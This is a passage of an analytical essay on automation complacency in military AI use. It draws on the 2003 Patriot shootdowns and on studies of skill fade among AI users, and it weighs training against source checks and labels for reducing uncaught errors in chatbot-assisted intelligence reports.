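On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April another Patriot unit also mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

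The British board of inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The jet's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked much of the wider air picture. The board also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the jet's flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

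The soldiers had therefore done roughly what their training taught them. A longer course with the same content might have made them do it faster.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticised training that relied on routine drills and a culture that trusted the automation without question. He thought operators need more skill when a machine does most of the work.

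Hawley reasoned that someone supervising an automated system needs to know more than someone doing the same job by hand, but gets far less practice. An operator who identifies aircraft by hand practises on hundreds of ordinary ones. A supervisor watching a computer identify them has almost nothing to do for hours, then has a minute to overrule it on a very unusual case. The supervisor needs everything the operator knew, as well as knowledge of how the computer classifies objects, where it goes wrong, and some information about what is in the sky that doesn't come from the computer. Hawley concluded that when a crew is poorly trained, a system that is supposed to need human approval is in effect fully automatic.

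The same distinction applies to a chatbot. A captain who can write a good prompt can operate it, but the colonel who signs the resulting plan is supervising the chatbot and has to know what a sound plan looks like, how language models fail and what is happening on the ground. Most of the public courses described earlier concentrate on teaching people to operate the tools.

Hawley's account is an experienced specialist's diagnosis, not an experiment. He didn't blame training alone, and he also wanted the Army to reconsider how much it had automated and what role it gave the crew.

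### Skills that fade

A supervisor's knowledge can also fade after the course. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) reports that experienced doctors at clinics in Poland who used AI to help spot colon cancer became worse at finding it without the AI. Before the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies studied. A few months after it arrived, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

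AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* summarises an MIT study with similar findings. For four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines and images were real. Help from a chatbot made them 21% more likely to be right, but by the fourth week their performance without it had dropped by 15.3%. This evidence is second-hand, the study was small, and four weeks is a short time to lose a skill. Some participants may have stopped trying once they no longer had help.

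People may not notice that they are getting worse. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which nearly everyone who worked with ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated more. So a course that teaches people about AI could raise their confidence faster than their performance.

A staff is most at risk of losing the ability to pick out what matters in a long set of reports, which officers need in order to judge a summary. A section could protect this skill by having analysts write one summary in ten themselves before looking at the chatbot's version, much as pilots fly some approaches by hand to stay in practice. This would take time, but it would also give the section a steady record of what the chatbot leaves out.

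### "The users need training"

After an AI failure, the proposal that attracts the least opposition is more training. The case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Errors do harm because users accept wrong output that they could have caught.
2. Users accept it because nobody has trained them to check.
3. Training would change what they do at work.
4. So training is the remedy.

The first premise fits the analyst who reported nuclear parts on the Chinese ship and could have opened the manifest. It doesn't fit the planners who received that report if they didn't know a chatbot had helped write it. It also doesn't fit a colonel who reads an accurate one-page summary that leaves out two families.

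The second premise is weaker. The Pakistani doctors had practised evaluating AI output critically, but many still followed bad advice. The Patriot crews had learned to trust the system. Lack of effort is also at most a partial explanation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from a model that researchers had chosen because it was usually wrong. They got 9% right, or 16% if they were paid for accuracy. People without the AI got 27%.

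The third premise depends on what is waiting for the user after the course. Suppose an intelligence section receives 60 AI-assisted reports a day, of which six contain a serious error. An analyst needs half an hour to check a report properly and can check 15 a day. Untrained analysts catch 60% of the errors in the reports they check, and trained ones catch 90%. With these invented numbers, the section lets through this many errors a day:

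| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Four analysts | 2.4 | 0.6 |

If a commander pays for a course and then cuts the section from four analysts to two, the section does worse than it did before the training, because half the reports go out unchecked. Training also stops twice as many errors in a section of four as in a section of two (1.8 a day instead of 0.9), because the analysts have time to use what they learned.

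Orders from above can also undo what training teaches. The January 2026 strategy emphasizes heavy use, which can make an officer who has learned to decline the tool seem slow to adopt it. A course that aims mainly to get more marines using GenAI.mil could meet that goal without reducing the number of uncaught errors, and could even increase it.

#### Two messages in May 2026

Users also hear different things from different leaders. AP reported in May 2026 that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said at a special forces conference in Tampa, Florida, that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He can imagine AI choosing targets one day, but people would first have to be confident that it would deliver violence only where they intend. His senior enlisted adviser, Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, talked about using AI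 for administrative work, and Melissa Johnson, the command's head of acquisition, talked about having it take over mundane tasks without replacing operators' judgement.

When AP asked about Bradley's remarks, an unnamed Pentagon official said the aim was battlefield tools that speed up strikes by helping troops find targets faster. Hegseth had told SpaceX employees in January that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

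Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that both descriptions of military AI are true, which seems right. The two uses also overlap. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who commands the Air Force's special operations forces, told Congress that his troops used AI bots during the Iran war to turn top-secret intelligence into a secret version within seconds, so they could share it with drone operators. This seemingly clerical task includes choosing what to remove. If the bot removes a warning that a source is unreliable, no course can help the drone operator notice, because the operator isn't cleared to see the original.

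Even after a good course, a sergeant has to work out whether the commander wants a careful answer or a fast one. Bradley's caution gives subordinates some protection from criticism if they work slowly. It evidently doesn't influence everyone, since the false report about the Chinese ship came from a special operations analyst that same spring.

#### The reply from trainers

Defenders of training can answer that every alternative also depends on competent people. Somebody has to know what a yellow light means and whether the three models behind it could share a mistake. Somebody also has to design the screen, set the staffing and write the procedure, and a colonel who has never seen a chatbot invent a source is unlikely to ask for more reviewers. The trial of traffic lights tested only doctors who already had AI training, so it does not show whether the lights would help people without any.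 Romeo and Conti warn that explanations can mislead inexperienced users, which also suggests that good design works better for people who already have some knowledge.

This is a strong reply, and it supports a more modest version of the argument. Most of the other remedies need training to work, and training makes extra time and staff more valuable. But that doesn't mean a force should spend its next hour or dollar on a course. If a section has four trained analysts and a screen that hides the original reports, it should spend that time and money on fixing the screen.

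It also matters whom a force trains. Commanders and programme managers usually decide on staffing, deadlines and software. An hour of training that persuades one of them to stop counting reports per day could do more good than an hour with each analyst.

### Source checks and labels

Two procedures compete most directly with training for a staff's time. One is a mandatory source check, in which a named person opens the source of each main claim. The other is the use of AI labels, which the Army and Marine Corps already ask for.

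Research on showing people sources is mildly encouraging. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people trust an AI's suggestions whether they were right or wrong, while clickable sources helped them accept more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones. Participants could choose whether to click. Requiring people to open the source should help more, though this is an inference from the mechanism, not a trial result.

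A source check has a practical advantage over a course because other people can see whether it happened. A supervisor can open the same manifest at the same line, but can't easily see whether an analyst has retained a lesson from last spring. The check also works to some extent when the analyst is tired or new, but it can require expertise. Catching a misread line in the Chinese ship's manifest, for example, would have taken someone who knew about nuclear exports.

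Checking a summary's citations won't reveal what it leaves out, and people under pressure will sign for sources they haven't read. A force could discourage signing without reading by occasionally planting a report that cites the wrong page and seeing who signs for it.

Labels are easy to add but leave much more for the reader to work out. A planner who sees one knows to be careful but not what to be careful about, and similar general warnings had little effect in the experiments. Readers who distrust AI may discard a sound report because of the label, while those who trust AI may be reassured by it. A note of who checked which sources would be more informative, especially if it also listed what nobody had time to read.

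A force still needs labels so that it can find the documents a model helped to write when that model turns out to have been making the same mistake for a month. Neither courses nor source checks can replace labels for this purpose.

A command could compare these remedies by randomly assigning 40 intelligence sections to four equal groups. One group would take a course with planted errors, one would use the source check, one would do both and one would carry on as before. After three months, the command would send every section the same mixture of sound and faulty material and record what they release, what they wrongly hold back and how long they take. If the sections with only the source check did as well as those with both, the command could shorten the course. If they signed for sources they had misunderstood, the course would need to address those misunderstandings.
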